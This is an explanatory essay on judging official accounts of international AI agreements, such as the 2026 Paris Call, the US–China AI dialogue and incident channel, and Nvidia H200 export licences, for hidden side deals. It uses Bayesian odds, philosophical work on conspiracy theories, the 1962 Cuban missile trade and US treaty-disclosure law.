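# Official accounts of international AI agreements: how far to trust them, and how to judge whether there are hidden side deals

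## What an AI agreement is and what can be hidden in it

In an international AI agreement, governments, sometimes together with companies, make commitments about artificial intelligence or the chips that supply its processing power (compute). Some agreements concern safety, such as testing a model before release or warning another country of an accident. Others concern trade, especially which chips American companies may sell to China. Often the public has only an official account of an agreement, not an agreed text. An official account is what a government says about the agreement in a fact sheet, summit statement, interview or testimony. A common type is the readout, a summary of a meeting that one government writes alone.

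Readers of official accounts make the mistake of believing a version that leaves out something important, or of suspecting a secret deal when officials have published everything. It helps to start with the agreement's form, which largely determines what documents exist and who holds them.

### The forms an agreement can take

A treaty binds states in international law only after enough of them have ratified it, which means confirming their signature through their own domestic procedures. The Council of Europe (2026), a European human rights organisation, describes its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence as the first legally binding treaty in the field. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United States and the United Kingdom, but only one ratification, by the European Union in May 2026.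 The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, according to the legal journal eucrim. On that count it is not in force, so "legally binding" does not mean that it binds its signatories now.

Most AI diplomacy produces non-binding arrangements, which are political commitments that create no legal obligation. A government that breaks one may lose standing with its partners, but nobody can take it to court. The Paris Call of November 2026, which governments and AI companies signed together, is a current example.

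Leaders can also make an agreement orally without putting it in a written text, and the only full record may then be the notes of the people in the room. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. His remarks come from a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), records Xi urging that AI stay under human control but contains no mention of an agreement on military use. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would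 work.

An export licence can carry out an agreement between governments that is not recorded anywhere else. Export controls are rules that forbid the sale of listed technology abroad or require a licence for it. A licence is one government's permission to one seller, often with conditions on the buyer, the quantity or the use. No foreign government is formally a party to it, but governments bargain over licences. The current AI example is the H200, a chip from the American company Nvidia, which Chinese customers may buy only under licence.

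Finally, a company may make commitments to a foreign regulator. To win Chinese approval for its purchase of the networking company Mellanox in 2020, Nvidia accepted conditions from China's market regulator on how it would supply Chinese customers. Such arrangements can be made without diplomats, and the company's own government may have no reason to describe them in an official account.

### What is in place in December 2026

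The Paris Call has the fullest public text of the recent arrangements. In the version on the Government of the Netherlands website, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build mechanisms for shutting a model down, including during training and internal use. They promise to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments offer confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories also commit in general terms to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems, but in the detail they only recognise the value of stronger reporting on serious incidents and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The text contains no deadlines or penalties. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA,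 a French AI safety group, complained that the text lacks teeth.

Even here, the signatories and wording depend on which copy one reads. The Dutch copy lists nine governments and nine companies. The copy from the Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists six governments and ten companies, with a note that the list was still open. Late signatures would explain the three extra governments in the Dutch copy (Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom), but not why the Japanese company Sakana AI appears only in the Canadian list. The Dutch copy and the French presidency's copy, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), call for urgent results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Canadian copy lacks the word "verification", which means checking whether a party keeps an agreement.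 Canada appears to have posted its copy about an hour before France did, so the word is more likely missing because Canada posted an earlier draft than because it objected.

Neither the United States nor China signed the Paris Call, and their own arrangement is set out in much less detail. Its forerunner was an AI dialogue that the two countries' leaders agreed on in San Francisco in November 2023 and that officials opened in Geneva in May 2024, according to Fudan University. In May 2026, after Trump visited China, Beijing announced that the two leaders had agreed to government talks on AI, while the White House had made no formal announcement. In September, after Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives the Chinese version in two sentences. The American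 version, which uses Trump's preferred term "super intelligence", is hardly longer.

Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes a post by Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, saying that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". The two governments have announced talks and a way to warn each other, but no limit on what either may build.

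Access to chips depends mostly on American rules. Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. Earlier that week the Commerce Department had tightened controls on advanced chips again, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that AI chips and export controls were still in dispute when the leaders met. The only relevant Chinese promise on the public record is from the trade deal of late 2025, in which China agreed to end retaliation against American semiconductor manufacturers.

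### Four questions in place of one

Asking whether one can trust any of these arrangements is too blunt, because the question combines at least four others, and a single agreement can do well on one and badly on another.

It is fairly safe to say that the parties agreed on the incident channel, since both governments announced it. It is less safe to say that they agreed on the military understanding, because that claim comes from the American side. The answer also depends on what counts as an agreement. On 25 September, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the Washington summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House released its fact sheet, which included the dialogue and the channel, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The three analysts may still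 be right if "formal" means a signed text, but a reader who took them to mean that the leaders had agreed on nothing about AI would have been wrong.

Whether the published account is complete is a separate question. In mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If officials have settled those points and withheld them, the account is incomplete. But they may not have settled them yet, which would be unremarkable for an arrangement less than two months old. In that case, the account has not left out any agreed terms on those points.

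The two sides may also understand the same word differently. As Stan noted, the White House fact sheet does not define an incident. American officials might mean a model that slips out of its developer's control, while Chinese officials mean a cyberattack carried out with an American model. Each government could then keep the agreement as it understood it and still appear to the other to be cheating. This could happen without any secret term, and even if the full text were published.

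The last question is whether the parties are carrying out the agreement. A further exchange was due in November, according to the September announcements. Neither Xinhua's report of the Shenzhen meeting nor the Reuters report of Bessent's remarks mentions a session of the dialogue, so it remains unclear whether one took place. Low chip sales don't by themselves show that anyone has broken a promise, because a permission can be real and still lead to very little trade. Washington licenses the H200, but Bessent spoke of "a paucity of orders" from China, which he attributed to Chinese efforts to build a domestic chip supply.

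### Side deals, hidden linkages and undisclosed behaviour

People who suspect that an official account hides something often suspect different kinds of secrets. The differences matter because each kind leaves different evidence.

A side deal is a term or understanding that the parties attach to a public agreement and leave out of its published account. The best-known example was part of the settlement that ended the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The Soviet Union publicly withdrew its missiles from Cuba, and the United States pledged not to invade the island. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, had also privately assured the Soviet ambassador that American missiles would leave Turkey, and the administration kept that assurance out of its account. The public agreement was genuine, and both sides removed their missiles, but the account of it was incomplete. An AI equivalent would be a public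 agreement to allow chip sales with an unpublished limit on the number of chips.

In a hidden linkage, the parties secretly exchange a concession in one field for a concession in another. The Reagan administration secretly sold weapons to Iran in 1985 and 1986 in the hope that Iran would secure the release of American hostages in Lebanon. For AI, the obvious candidate would be an exchange of chip licences for shipments of rare earths, metals whose export China restricts. Governments often make such exchanges openly, too. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists Chinese commitments on fentanyl ingredients, rare earths and American chip companies as parts of one trade deal.

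The September 2026 summit is harder to judge. Its results covered the AI channel, tariffs, rare earths, coal purchases and military crisis communications, and the Chinese statement was one page long with little detail, according to an Associated Press report, ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The two governments could certainly have made an unannounced exchange between AI and trade, but that possibility is not evidence that they did.

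Undisclosed behaviour is conduct that a party conceals, whether or not any agreement covers it. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons but kept running a large secret programme to develop them. In AI, a company might train a model on smuggled chips, or a government might secretly build a large computing centre. This requires no bargain, and the other government may know as little about it as the public does.

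At least two parties know about a side deal, so it can come out through any of them, in a document, memoir or leak. Concessions made at the same time in unrelated fields may point to a hidden linkage. Concealed conduct may have no witness on the other side, but training a large model takes chips, electricity and money, which are hard to hide completely.

### Odds and likelihood ratios

Proof that a hidden side deal exists, or that none does, is rare. Readers usually have some degree of suspicion and a new piece of evidence. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, shows how far the evidence should change that suspicion, and it is easiest to use with odds instead of percentages. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, meaning one chance in favour for every four against.

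The other ingredient is the likelihood ratio: the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. The rule is a multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose there is a 20% chance, before any evidence from the particular case, that a chip agreement has an unpublished ceiling on quantity. A newspaper then reports that such a ceiling exists. If a report like that is three times as likely when there is a ceiling as when there is none, it raises the odds of a ceiling from 1:4 to 3:4, which is a probability of 3/7, or about 43%.

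Counting cases gives the same result. Suppose that 20 of 100 such agreements have a hidden ceiling and 80 do not. If newspapers report a ceiling in 30% of the cases that have one and in 10% of those that do not, they produce 6 correct reports and 8 false ones, so 6 of the 14 reports, or 43%, are correct. A report therefore more than doubles the probability of a hidden ceiling, from 20% to 43%, but there is still more likely to be no ceiling. This surprises people who consider only how well the evidence fits their suspicion and forget how many agreements without a ceiling would produce the same evidence.

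Evidence that is equally likely whether the hypothesis is true or false has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the odds. The crowded agenda of the September summit has a ratio close to 1, because leaders of large countries discuss trade, security and technology together whether or not they are secretly trading one for another. A ratio below 1 counts against the hypothesis. If the reader had instead found something only a third as likely with a hidden ceiling as without one, the odds would have fallen from 1:4 to 1:12, a probability of about 8%.

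## Choosing a starting probability: how often governments hide terms, and why

The starting probability can matter more than the evidence. A newspaper report with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises a 2% probability of a hidden term to about 6%, and a 50% probability to 75%. Two readers who agree about the quality of the report may therefore still disagree about whether the agreement has a hidden term.

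Philosophers have argued over what starting probability to give such suspicions, mostly in work on conspiracy theories. *Of Conspiracy Theories* (Keeley, 1999) defines a conspiracy theory neutrally, as an explanation of a historical event by the actions of a small group working in secret. By this definition, the suspicion that two governments have made a side deal is a conspiracy theory, and so is the accepted history of the Reagan administration's arms sales to Iran.

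### The dispute over default trust

In *Radically Socialized Knowledge and Conspiracy Theories*, Neil Levy (2007) argued that it is almost never rational to accept a conspiracy theory over the account of the relevant epistemic authorities (the people society recognises as experts on the matter). He reasoned that people depend on one another for most of what they know, so someone who rejects the experts risks losing contact with the community they would need to help check their own theory.

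Levy's critics reply that officials are often not experts in this sense. Dentith argues in *Expertise and conspiracy theories* that even philosophers, including Levy, confuse holding a position of authority with having expertise. Hayward (2023) points out in *The Applied Epistemology of Official Stories* that Levy himself asks for deference only to institutions that the rest of civil society accepts as authorities on the subject.

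Given that limit, Levy's argument gives little support to a government's account of its own agreement. The officials who wrote the White House fact sheet on the September summit know better than any outsider what the two sides agreed, but they also care how the agreement looks, and no independent body has checked the fact sheet. The argument applies better to outside observers. If trade lawyers, chip analysts and reporters in several countries examined a deal and found no hidden ceiling on sales, a reader without special knowledge should hesitate to disagree.

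Hayward recommends "critical receptiveness" towards official stories instead of automatic deference. He argues that people challenge few of the things officials tell them, so a serious challenge may mean that someone has noticed a real fault. In trade and technology diplomacy, a challenge is weak evidence of a fault, because political opponents and rival companies attack most large agreements whatever they contain. Simpson and Handfield (2025) share the aim of Levy's later book *Bad Beliefs*, which is to improve the information that reaches the public, but they criticised its stronger claim that people can rationally defer to authorities without question.

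Keeley distrusted some conspiracy theories because they need more and more accomplices. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, some people suspected that a few agents of one federal agency had known of the plot and covered up their failure to stop it. When the FBI and the press found no such cover-up, believers had to conclude that they were part of it too. People who continue in this way end up distrusting so many institutions that they have little left to base any belief on. The more usual complaint is that nothing could refute these theories, because believers treat contrary evidence as part of the cover-up. Keeley thought believers can reasonably do this when powerful people really are hiding something, as Richard Nixon was over Watergate.

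A reader can apply the same check to a side deal by listing everyone who would have to keep quiet. An unwritten promise between two leaders needs only a handful of people, while a secret ceiling on chip sales would probably also need licensing officials, managers at Nvidia and Chinese buyers. But the check has limits. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories* (2020) notes that only theories about conspiracies with pervasive influence on public institutions require such widespread scepticism, and most suspected side deals are much smaller. The Cuban missile settlement of 1962 is also a counterexample to Keeley's claim that government agencies leak too much to keep an explosive secret for long.

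Philosophers on the other side, called particularists, hold that one must judge each conspiracy theory on its own evidence. Keeley gave them a starting point when he admitted that he had no test for sorting good theories from bad ones in advance, because Watergate and the Iran arms sales had every feature he listed as typical of unwarranted theories. Dentith, in *Conspiracy theories on the basis of the evidence*, added that officials commit the same faults that people blame conspiracy theorists for. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the British and American governments left out evidence against their claim that Iraq was still developing weapons of mass destruction, and asked the public to trust intelligence it could not see. Dentith advises remaining agnostic about the weight of secret evidence unless public evidence supports it.

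Dentith also says that people who know their government has deceived them before will find a new deception more plausible than those who think they live in an open society, and sees no easy way to dismiss that history. Dentith had already argued in *When inferring to a conspiracy might be the best explanation* (2016) that conspiracies are not clearly unlikely to begin with, and that how likely they are depends on what one counts as a conspiracy.

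Generalists think there are reasons to doubt conspiracy theories as a class. Harris (2024) takes this view in *Where conspiracy theories come from, what they do, and what to do*, and says the reasons are strong but good evidence can overcome them. However, he uses a narrower definition, which covers only theories that oppose the consensus of the relevant experts. In *Genuine Generalism*, Thorpe and Kallestrup (2025) concluded that the dispute in its existing form is merely verbal, since each side is right about what it means by the term. They then defended generalism on what they take to be the ordinary meaning. Dentith and Pigden (2026) replied to Harris at a conference in July that general arguments against conspiracy theories are either true but unimportant or important but false.

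Much of this disagreement disappears when a reader of AI agreements thinks in terms of odds. The particularists are right that calling a suspicion a "conspiracy theory" doesn't settle whether it is true. But judging a case on its evidence still requires a starting probability, and how often similar suspicions have proved correct is part of the evidence. "Conspiracy theories" are too varied to provide that probability, because they include both claims of faked moon landings and suspicions of secret treaty annexes. A better estimate has to come from the record of agreements between governments.

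Harris adds that, whichever side is right, an unreliable source is not reliably wrong, so its statements deserve little weight but are no reason to believe the opposite. If a government would deny a side deal whether or not there was one, its denial has a likelihood ratio close to 1, which makes it almost no evidence either way.

### Why governments keep terms secret

A government that hides a term usually wants to keep it from particular people, often its opponents at home. *A (Qualified) Defense of Secret Agreements* (Deeks 2017), a legal study of secret commitments between states, lists five reasons for secrecy. One of the more troubling is the wish to avoid public scrutiny. A related reason is that the commitment may be legally doubtful. An American president who promised larger chip sales might want to hide the promise from members of Congress who favour tighter controls. A Chinese leader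 who promised to buy American chips might want to hide that from the domestic industry he is trying to build.

Sometimes a government keeps quiet for its partner's sake. Deeks found that some states fear publication would make them look weak or suggest they had given up part of their sovereignty. The United States' secret arrangements with Pakistan and Tunisia on drone flights may be examples. A government may also hide a concession to a rival from its allies if they would see it as a betrayal.

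Secrecy can also make an agreement possible, because rivals may be unwilling to describe their weapons in public. Deeks suggests that Russia and the United States might negotiate over nuclear arms only if they can discuss the number and type of those arms in secret. Bessent expects an exchange of methods for testing AI models, which could raise the same difficulty, since a good test for a dangerous ability may also show others how to bring that ability out.

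Negotiators also use secrecy to protect their bargaining position, since a concession offered to one partner may lead others to ask for the same. The American government classified the drafts of the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement among Pacific countries. Kaminski (2015), in *Don't Keep the Trans-Pacific Partnership Talks Secret*, complained that a leaked chapter would stay classified for four years even if the talks failed. This kind of secrecy is routine and covers drafts and offers. It is not evidence of whether the final text will be complete.

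Almost every agreement has a part that someone would dislike, so a motive for secrecy is weak evidence of a hidden term on its own. It becomes more useful when it fits a specific term. Judging that fit means asking who would object to the term and whether the government could carry it out without those people noticing.

John Mearsheimer, an American political scientist, expected to find that governments often lie to each other. In *Why Leaders Lie* (2011), he reports finding little such lying and concludes that leaders seem more inclined to lie to their own people than to other countries. According to The Christian Science Monitor's review of the book, his explanation is that citizens are disposed to believe their leaders, whereas foreign governments look at military capabilities, which they can check more easily than words.

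Mearsheimer's claim rests on historical cases, and he concedes that nobody can measure how often officials lie to each other. The Christian Science Monitor also criticised him for counting only lies that statesmen and diplomats tell one another, because governments now often communicate through the mass media, and a false statement on American television also reaches Beijing.

Mearsheimer's argument still helps with side deals, in which the other government knows the hidden term and the public does not. According to the Cato Institute's *Why US Leaders Deceive Their Own People*, he grants that spin (presenting true facts in a flattering way) and concealment are pervasive in international politics. This suggests that an official account of an AI agreement is more likely to be selective than false. Mearsheimer also thinks that officials in democracies are more likely than autocrats to deceive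 their own people. That is not a reason to trust Chinese accounts over American ones, because a government without elections or a free press can more easily say nothing at all.

### Secret agreements that have come to light

Secret agreements had a bad name after the First World War because governments had used them to draw other states into the fighting and divide the expected gains. Woodrow Wilson called for "open covenants of peace, openly arrived at", and states now have a legal duty to register or publish many of their treaties. But Deeks found that secret commitments are common. She estimates that the United States makes about a dozen legally binding secret agreements a year, and probably many more that are only politically binding.

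The commitments she found fall into five groups: intelligence cooperation, military cooperation, nuclear weapons, restrictions on the use of conventional weapons, and economic commitments. Some were recent. In July 2017 Russia and the United States secretly agreed to keep Iranian-backed fighters out of certain areas of Syria. In 2013 and 2014 Qatar secretly promised its Gulf neighbours that it would limit its support for hostile groups in their countries.

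Deeks then compared the American commitments with the United Nations Charter of 1945, which restricts the use of force. Most of the commitments that had become public were consistent with the Charter, at least as the United States has traditionally read it. They tended to help a state defend itself, reduce the risk of armed conflict, or advance human rights and other international law. One exception from outside the United States came in 1956, when Britain, France and Israel secretly planned an Israeli attack on Egypt, after which the British and French intervened while posing as peacekeepers.

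Deeks suggests that the record may be good because states have absorbed the Charter's rules, or because they fear that an unlawful deal will leak or that their partner will change its mind. In another essay, *Substance of Secret Agreements and the Role of Government Lawyers*, she gives part of the credit to the lawyers who draft these agreements, because their training inclines them to stay within the law. But she acknowledges that many secret commitments have never become public, and that some of those may be worse than the known ones.

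This last possibility is a selection problem, because researchers can study only the secrets that someone has exposed. Suppose that governments made 100 secret agreements, of which 20 broke the Charter. If 30% of the lawful ones came to light but only 10% of the unlawful ones, because governments guarded those more carefully, a researcher would see 24 lawful agreements and 2 unlawful ones, and the unlawful share would look like about 8% instead of 20%. But unlawful agreements could instead be the ones exposed more often, since officials and reporters have more reason to reveal a scandal than a routine arrangement. If 10% of the lawful agreements and 30% of the unlawful ones came out, the researcher would see 8 and 6, and the unlawful share would look like about 43%. Without knowing which kind is more likely to be exposed, we cannot tell in which direction Deeks's result is wrong.

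Her survey has two further limits as a guide to AI agreements. First, it gives a count of a dozen a year, but to calculate a starting probability, a reader would also need to know how many comparable agreements had no secret terms. Second, compliance with the Charter is weak evidence that an official account is complete. A secret ceiling on chip sales would be consistent with the Charter. So was the secret American promise to remove missiles from Turkey during the Cuban missile crisis, which lowered the risk of nuclear war and which American officials denied for a quarter of a century.

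### The missile trade of 1962

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. The United States had its own Jupiter nuclear missiles in Turkey, a NATO member. On 26 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, implied in a letter that he would withdraw the Cuban missiles if the Americans promised not to invade the island. In a second letter the next morning, he also demanded that they remove the Jupiters.

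President Kennedy gave two answers that evening, according to a collection of documents on the episode from the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified records. In a formal letter, he accepted the terms of 26 October and left out Turkey. His brother Robert, the attorney general, then met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and told him privately that the United States would remove the Jupiters too. Dobrynin cabled Moscow that night that, according to Robert Kennedy, the withdrawal would take four or five months and the president could say nothing about it in public, because NATO had formally approved the missiles and announcing their removal under Soviet pressure would "seriously tear apart NATO".

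Khrushchev announced on 28 October that he was withdrawing his missiles, and the same day he wrote privately to Kennedy to confirm the arrangement on Turkey. Robert Kennedy handed the letter back. He told Dobrynin that the Americans would keep their promise but wanted no written record, because "who knows where and when such letters can surface or be somehow published". He added that such a document could ruin his political career. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022) quotes this exchange from Dobrynin's report. The exchange shows that the brothers were hiding the trade from American voters as well as from NATO.

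Kennedy had begun to mislead people within hours of Khrushchev's announcement. He told former president Truman by telephone that "we rejected" the demand over Turkey, although he had agreed to it, and gave Eisenhower and Hoover similar accounts. He then secretly helped a friend, the journalist Charles Bartlett, with an article for *The Saturday Evening Post* that gave the public the same false story. It described his UN ambassador, Adlai Stevenson, as an appeaser who had wanted to trade American bases for Cuban ones. Kennedy had pencilled the harshest line into the draft himself.

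The Jupiters left Turkey by the end of April 1963, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers*, and Khrushchev kept silent about the promise. Officials said Kennedy withdrew the missiles because the crisis had convinced him that he did not want them there. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later called this explanation accurate but incomplete. An attentive reader in 1963 could have noticed that the Jupiters were gone six months after Khrushchev publicly demanded their removal. But Kennedy had wanted them removed even before the crisis, so he might have withdrawn them without a deal.

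The truth came out gradually. In *Thirteen Days*, published posthumously in 1969, Robert Kennedy revealed that he and Dobrynin had discussed the Jupiters, but wrote that he had refused any exchange. Khrushchev stated flatly in the second volume of his memoirs, published in 1974, that President Kennedy had promised to remove the missiles in return. In 1980, Bernstein used declassified American papers in *Cuban Missile Crisis* to establish that the president had privately made "a hedged promise". Several of Kennedy's former advisers confirmed the private assurance in Time's *The Lessons of the Cuban Missile Crisis* in 1982, but still refused to call it a deal.

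Bundy described the concealment in a 1988 book. He wrote that nine people had known of the message and that, as far as he knew, none of them had told anyone else. "We denied in every forum that there was any deal", he admitted, adding that in the narrowest sense the denials were usually true. Theodore Sorensen, President Kennedy's former speechwriter, explained the gap in *Thirteen Days* at a conference in Moscow in January 1989. He said Robert Kennedy's diary had been "very explicit" that the Jupiters were part of the deal, but that he had cut the passage when he edited the book because the trade was still secret.

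The case disproves Keeley's claim that an explosive secret cannot last, at least when so few people share it. Historians tell the story because it is exceptional, so it does not show how often governments keep such secrets.

### Setting the number

The first step is to state the suspicion precisely enough that evidence could settle it. "They are hiding something" could mean anything from an unlisted telephone number to a secret alliance. In the 1962 settlement, the published letters contained nothing false, but they left out Robert Kennedy's promise, and officials denied it. Anyone who suspected an unpublished term would have been right even without the denials, but a suspicion that officials were lying was right only because of them.

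Adding a claim to a hypothesis cannot make it more probable. Any agreement with a secret term that contradicts the official account also has an unpublished term, so a contradictory secret term cannot be more probable than an unpublished term of any kind. The figures in this table are illustrative, because nobody has a complete list of secret terms from which to calculate actual frequencies.

| Hypothesis about an agreement | Starting probability (illustrative) | After evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 50% |
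|---|---|---|---|
| Some term or working detail is unpublished | 90% | 96% | already above 50% |
| An unpublished term is important enough to change a reader's view of the agreement | 30% | 56% | about 2.3 |
| An unpublished term contradicts the official account | 3% | 8% | about 32 |
| One particular term, named in advance, exists and contradicts the official account | 0.5% | 1.5% | 199 |

The first figure is high because officials seldom publish every working detail. The US–China incident channel presumably has, or will have, named contacts and procedures, and few people would expect a fact sheet to list them. The third is low for the reasons that Mearsheimer and Deeks give: a government can usually achieve its purpose by concealing a term without making a false statement, and a false statement does more harm if it is exposed. The 20% used earlier for an unpublished ceiling on chip sales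 is lower than the second figure because a ceiling is only one of the important terms that might go unpublished in a chip agreement.

A common mistake is to use evidence for a modest hypothesis to support a stronger one. Discovering that an agreement has an unpublished annex confirms the first hypothesis in the table. But agreements that officials describe honestly have such annexes too, so the discovery should barely change the probability that officials are lying about the terms.

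The next step is to choose a reference class, the set of past cases from which the starting probability comes. A licence for H200 chips could belong to several. It is one of the American government's dealings with other countries, most of which are routine. It is also an export licence, and officials usually keep the conditions of such licences confidential. And it resembles bargains between rival powers, such as the missile trade of 1962, because presidents discuss it at summits. The best class shares the features that matter for secrecy: the form of the agreement, who would object to the suspected term, and whether the parties could carry it out unnoticed. For an unpublished ceiling on sales, export licences are a better match than missile crises.

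Readers who judge from famous cases will overestimate how often governments hide terms. Cuba and the arms sales to Iran are remembered because they became scandals, while thousands of agreements with no important hidden term are forgotten. But counting only exposed secrets and assuming that every other agreement was honest gives too low an estimate, because some secrets have not come out.

When two reference classes seem equally reasonable, it helps to do the calculation with both. Suppose one class suggests a 5% chance of a hidden ceiling and the other 40%. A press report with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises the first to 14% and the second to 67%. The reader's conclusion then depends mainly on the choice of class, so it is more honest to give the whole range until stronger evidence appears. A likelihood ratio of 100 would raise the two estimates to 84% and 99%, and the choice would hardly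 matter.

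## Finding the text: what must be published and what may lawfully stay secret

The best evidence of what two governments agreed is the text, if there is one. A reader who cannot find it should first ask whether any law required the governments to publish it. Much of AI diplomacy is subject to no such law, and when a law does require publication, officials often publish late.

### The duty to register treaties

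Article 102 of the UN Charter requires member states to register every treaty and international agreement with the UN Secretariat, which then publishes it. The penalty for not registering is small. A state cannot invoke an unregistered agreement before a UN body, including the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states.

An unregistered agreement still binds the states that made it. In 1990 Qatar and Bahrain signed the minutes of a meeting, which Qatar registered six months later. Bahrain argued before the International Court of Justice that the delay showed Qatar had not thought of the minutes as an agreement. In 1994 the court disagreed, holding that registering an agreement late, or not at all, does not affect its validity.

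*Introduction to the Symposium on Megan Donaldson* (Deeks, 2018) summarises an argument by the international lawyer Danae Azaria that much of international law applies in the same way whether or not a treaty is public. If one party breaks a secret treaty, the other can suspend some of its own obligations in return without revealing the treaty, or take the case to a tribunal outside the UN. States can also use an unpublished agreement to interpret a published one, so publishing a treaty in full does not rule out a side deal. If the United States and China signed a treaty banning "dangerous" training runs and published every word of it, they could still agree privately how much compute makes a run dangerous, and that understanding would count in interpreting the treaty.

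In the history of secret treaties that Azaria was discussing, Megan Donaldson studied how these treaties survived after governments had accepted that treaties should be public. She found that France, the United Kingdom and the United States supported publication in general but resisted it in particular cases. Foreign ministry lawyers pushed for registration where they could and, where politics made that impossible, tried to minimise the breach of international law. Donaldson takes the survival of secret treaties as a sign that states believe in keeping their agreements. Azaria adds that it may also show their confidence in enforcing agreements without the UN. On either view, states may take a secret promise seriously.

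Governments can avoid having to register an arrangement under Article 102 by making it non-binding. But a document's name does not settle whether it is binding. In a 1978 case between Greece and Turkey, the court looked at the terms of a joint communiqué by the two prime ministers, and the circumstances in which they wrote it, to decide whether it was an agreement. The court found that this communiqué did not give it jurisdiction, but a summit statement could in principle be binding. The Paris Call and the US–China incident channel appear to be political commitments, so their absence from the UN's register is not evidence that they are being concealed.

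### What American law requires

The Senate approves few of the United States' international agreements. Between 1939 and 1989 the country made 702 treaties with the Senate's consent and 11,698 executive agreements without it (Bradley, 2024, *Amendments to the Case-Zablocki Act Concerning Reporting and Publication of International Agreements*). After a Senate inquiry found military aid and base agreements that Congress had known nothing about, Congress passed the Case-Zablocki Act of 1972, which required the State Department to send it the text of each executive agreement within 60 days of its entry into force. The executive branch held that the Act did not cover non-binding arrangements, which left a large gap in reporting.

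Congress closed part of the gap with an amendment that took effect in September 2023. Every month, the State Department must now send congressional leaders and the two foreign affairs committees the texts officials concluded in the previous month. It must also publish most of them on its website within about 120 days after they take effect, along with the legal authority for each.

These rules cover a non-binding arrangement if it "could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact" on American foreign policy, or if either committee's chair or senior member from the other party asks about it in writing. The senior Democrat on the Senate committee used this power in April 2025 to request the text of an arrangement with El Salvador on detaining people the United States had deported. The State Department included the text in its May report, according to the Congressional Research Service's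 *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026).

| Commitment | Must the text go to Congress? | Must the public get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Binding executive agreement | Yes, monthly | Yes, within 120 days, with exceptions |
| Significant non-binding arrangement | Yes, monthly | Yes, within about 120 days, with exceptions |
| Either of these, if classified | Yes | No |
| Non-binding arrangement under defence or intelligence authority | No | No |
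| Oral binding agreement | Yes, officials must write it down | Yes, with exceptions |
| Oral non-binding arrangement | Unclear | Unclear |
| Export licence for an American company | Outside the Act | Outside the Act |

The exclusion for defence and intelligence is large. According to the Cato Institute, the Defense Department responded to a lawsuit by identifying more than 6,000 of its own non-binding agreements. Disclosure rules for trade are also weak. According to *Trade Transparency*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, few rules require the government to publish its trade agreements or report them to Congress, and agencies dispute whether those rules apply to them.

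The understanding on military AI that Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting could fall into two of these gaps, because it seems to have been oral and may rest on the Defense Department's authority. But its subject alone does not exempt it from the Act, since the State Department has reported a multilateral political understanding on the responsible military use of AI.

### How well officials comply

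Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith (2020), in *The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements*, examined how the older rules worked between early 1989 and early 2017. They used the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records, to obtain thousands of the background statements the State Department had sent to Congress with its agreements. They compared these with other databases and interviewed people who knew the system. Reports to Congress were often late or missing, and the State Department had not published most of the agreements. Hundreds never reached Congress, according to Anderson (2026), in *Why We're Suing the State Department Over International Agreements*.

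Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), has since checked the amended system. GAO's *International Commitments* (2026) covers the 311 agreements and arrangements that the State Department reported between October 2023 and March 2025. Hollis (2026), in *GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice*, counts 88 of them as non-binding. The department reported 90 of the 311 to Congress late. From a sample, GAO estimated that the department had published 77% of the binding agreements that the law required it to publish, but only 38% on time. For non-binding arrangements, GAO estimated that it had published 100%, with 78% on time.

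These percentages cover only agreements the State Department knew about. The department does not ask other agencies to confirm that they have handed over all their agreements, and GAO concluded that the department cannot be reasonably sure its reports are complete.

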